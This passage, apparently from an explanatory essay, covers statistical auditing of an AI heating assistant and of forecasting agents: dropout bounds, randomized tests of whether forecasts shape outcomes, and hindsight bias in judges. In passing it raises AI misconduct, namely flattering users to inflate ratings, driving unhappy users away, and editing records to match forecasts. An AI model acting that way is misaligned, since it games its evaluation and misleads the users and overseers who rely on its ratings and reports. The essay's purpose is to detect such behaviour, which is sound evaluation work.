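Suppose the 36 lowest ratings in the app's group average 3.5. All 160 ratings add up to 1,056, and dropping the lowest 36 leaves 930, for an average of 7.5. The assistant then trails by 0.1 instead of leading by 0.8. Now suppose the 36 highest ratings average 9.0. Dropping those instead lowers the app's average to 5.9, and the assistant's lead grows to 1.5. The first case fits an assistant that drives unhappy people away, and the second fits one that solves people's problems so well that they forget about the assistant.

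The assistant's effect on ratings therefore lies between −0.1 and 1.5, before allowing for sampling error. These bounds account only for dropout. Flattery could still produce a range entirely above zero, so the developer still needs the blind judges. The bounds also cover only the people who would answer in either group, whom *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) calls always-reporters. They leave out the households the assistant drove away, which it may have served worst.

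### How far to trust the bounds

The one-direction assumption greatly narrows the range. For wages four years after applicants entered the study, it let Lee rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Filling in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values instead gave a range from −75% to 80%.

*Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) emphasises that the assumption doesn't follow from random assignment and needs its own justification. It would fail if the heating assistant annoyed some people into leaving and charmed others into responding who would never have answered a survey about a timer app. A system that flatters people could easily do both. Lee describes a version that doesn't need the assumption but works only when the two response rates add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 142%, so at least 42% of households, or 84 in each group,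 would answer either way. But the developer would have to trim 76 ratings from one group and 40 from the other, and the range would be much wider.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, shows that the answer can differ between tasks in the same study. On one task, the treated group scored 4.96 points lower. Trimming 23.7% of the control group gave a range from −7.01 to −3.34, so the effect was negative at both extremes. On another task, the treated group scored 0.77 points higher, but trimming 29.3% gave a range from −1.58 to 1.90, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

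Conversations with AI can also cause uneven dropout. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. In the group in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, 32 people dropped out, compared with 3 in a group that debated cats and dogs with the AI and none in a group that read a list of facts. The main analysis counted those who left as unchanged. With trimming, the ranges for all the significant results excluded zero, but when the researchers allowed for sampling error, the ranges for the comparisons with the fact list included it.

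Costello and colleagues ran their second experiment after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and followed up about a month later. People who had talked to the AI about the killing believed other popular conspiracy theories 3.3 points less than the rest did. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had been less likely to return, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have recorded, so it helps to record many of them on day 0.

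Recruiting more households would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't bring the two bounds closer together, because the distance between them depends on the gap in response rates and the spread of the ratings. Reaching the people who left would help much more. If a paid phone call persuaded 30 more of the assistant's users to answer, the developer would have to trim 6 ratings instead of 36.

### Testing whether a forecast changes the outcome

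An agent that makes forecasts needs a different test, because its forecast may have helped cause the event that decides its score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. A bleak estimate may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. But patients with bleak estimates were also sicker to begin with, so comparing what happened after optimistic and pessimistic forecasts won't show whether the forecasts affected the outcomes.

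Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, separate the two explanations by assigning predictions at random. For each case, a coin flip decides whether the prediction is "yes" or "no". A chi-squared test then compares how often the event happened after each prediction. A difference too large to be due to chance means the predictions affected the outcomes.

Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the chances of the event after a "no" and a "yes". If $m$ is the average of these two chances, the formula that Gower-Winter and Krempl derive for the number of cases needed in each group comes to

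$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2},$$

where 3.841 is the test's threshold for significance at the 5% level. If a forecast of failure raises a supplier's chance of failing from 50% to 60%, the test needs about 190 suppliers per group. If it raises the chance only to 51%, the test needs about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic, because with that many cases a typical result only just reaches the threshold, and the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available, and a negative result doesn't rule such effects out.

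The researchers knew of no dataset built to study this question, so they used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommendations at random positions on the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Whether an item appeared on the left or the right affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. The test can therefore work on real records, but this result doesn't show how often forecasts change events, because an item's position on a page isn't a forecast.

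Gower-Winter and Krempl leave late outcomes and unreliable records for future work, and delayed evaluation may involve both. If an agent edited the record to match whatever forecast it had issued, the test would find an effect even though the event had not changed. The developer would still need an independent reading of the event to tell whether the event or only the record had changed. The test can also miss an effect that helps some suppliers and harms others equally.

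Random forecasts of death or bankruptcy could do serious harm. To test whether releasing forecasts changes outcomes, a developer could instead withhold the agent's real forecasts in a random half of the cases and compare the two halves.

### When an uninfluenced judge is wrong

A judge the agent has never influenced can still judge badly after seeing the outcome. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Telling them that one ending had happened raised the probability they gave it by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the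 ending, they still overestimated the probability they would have given it.

Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists a successful attempt with 890 people in 2021 and failed attempts in 2024 and 2025.

Outcome bias is a related error in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a man with heart disease had an operation that kills 8% of patients. Across the cases, students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it had turned out well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom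 saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. The bias appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Random assignment removes part of this problem from the audit, because both groups have good and bad luck, but it doesn't help when one system takes more risks. Suppose the heating assistant advises people to switch off the frost protection on their pipes. In a mild winter this saves gas and nothing freezes, so judges who see low bills and no damage will approve. The company could ask a second panel to judge the advice using only information available on the day the assistant gave it.

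The second panel shouldn't replace the first. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and especially when the decision-maker has a reason to mislead the judge. An agent that is rewarded based on ratings may have such a reason.

AI judges may need similar precautions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce several biases, including hindsight bias. This didn't help consistently across models and tasks. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reports more success with a three-sentence note on decision quality. Language-model agents wrote lessons from an earlier run whose result was due to chance, then chose between a more reliable tool and a less reliable one. With the note, they picked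 the less reliable tool in only 7.5% of cases that followed an unlucky failure.

### Better criteria and small shifts

The goals recorded on day 0 can't reflect what people learn later, such as that a cold bedroom is making a child's asthma worse. The company could have the interviewer return on day 30 to record any changes and the reasons for them, then ask the judges to score the outcome by both sets of goals. Changes that make the assistant's failures matter less deserve a closer look, particularly if they are rare among the app's users. There is little reason for suspicion if a household raises its standards and so thinks less of the assistant's earlier work.

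With 124 and 160 ratings in the two groups and a standard deviation of 2, a difference must be at least about 0.7 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points, the audit would need about 6,300 ratings in each group. Few companies would pay for that many interviews and blind judgements, so training that uses more ratings than the audit could reward an influence too small for the audit to detect.
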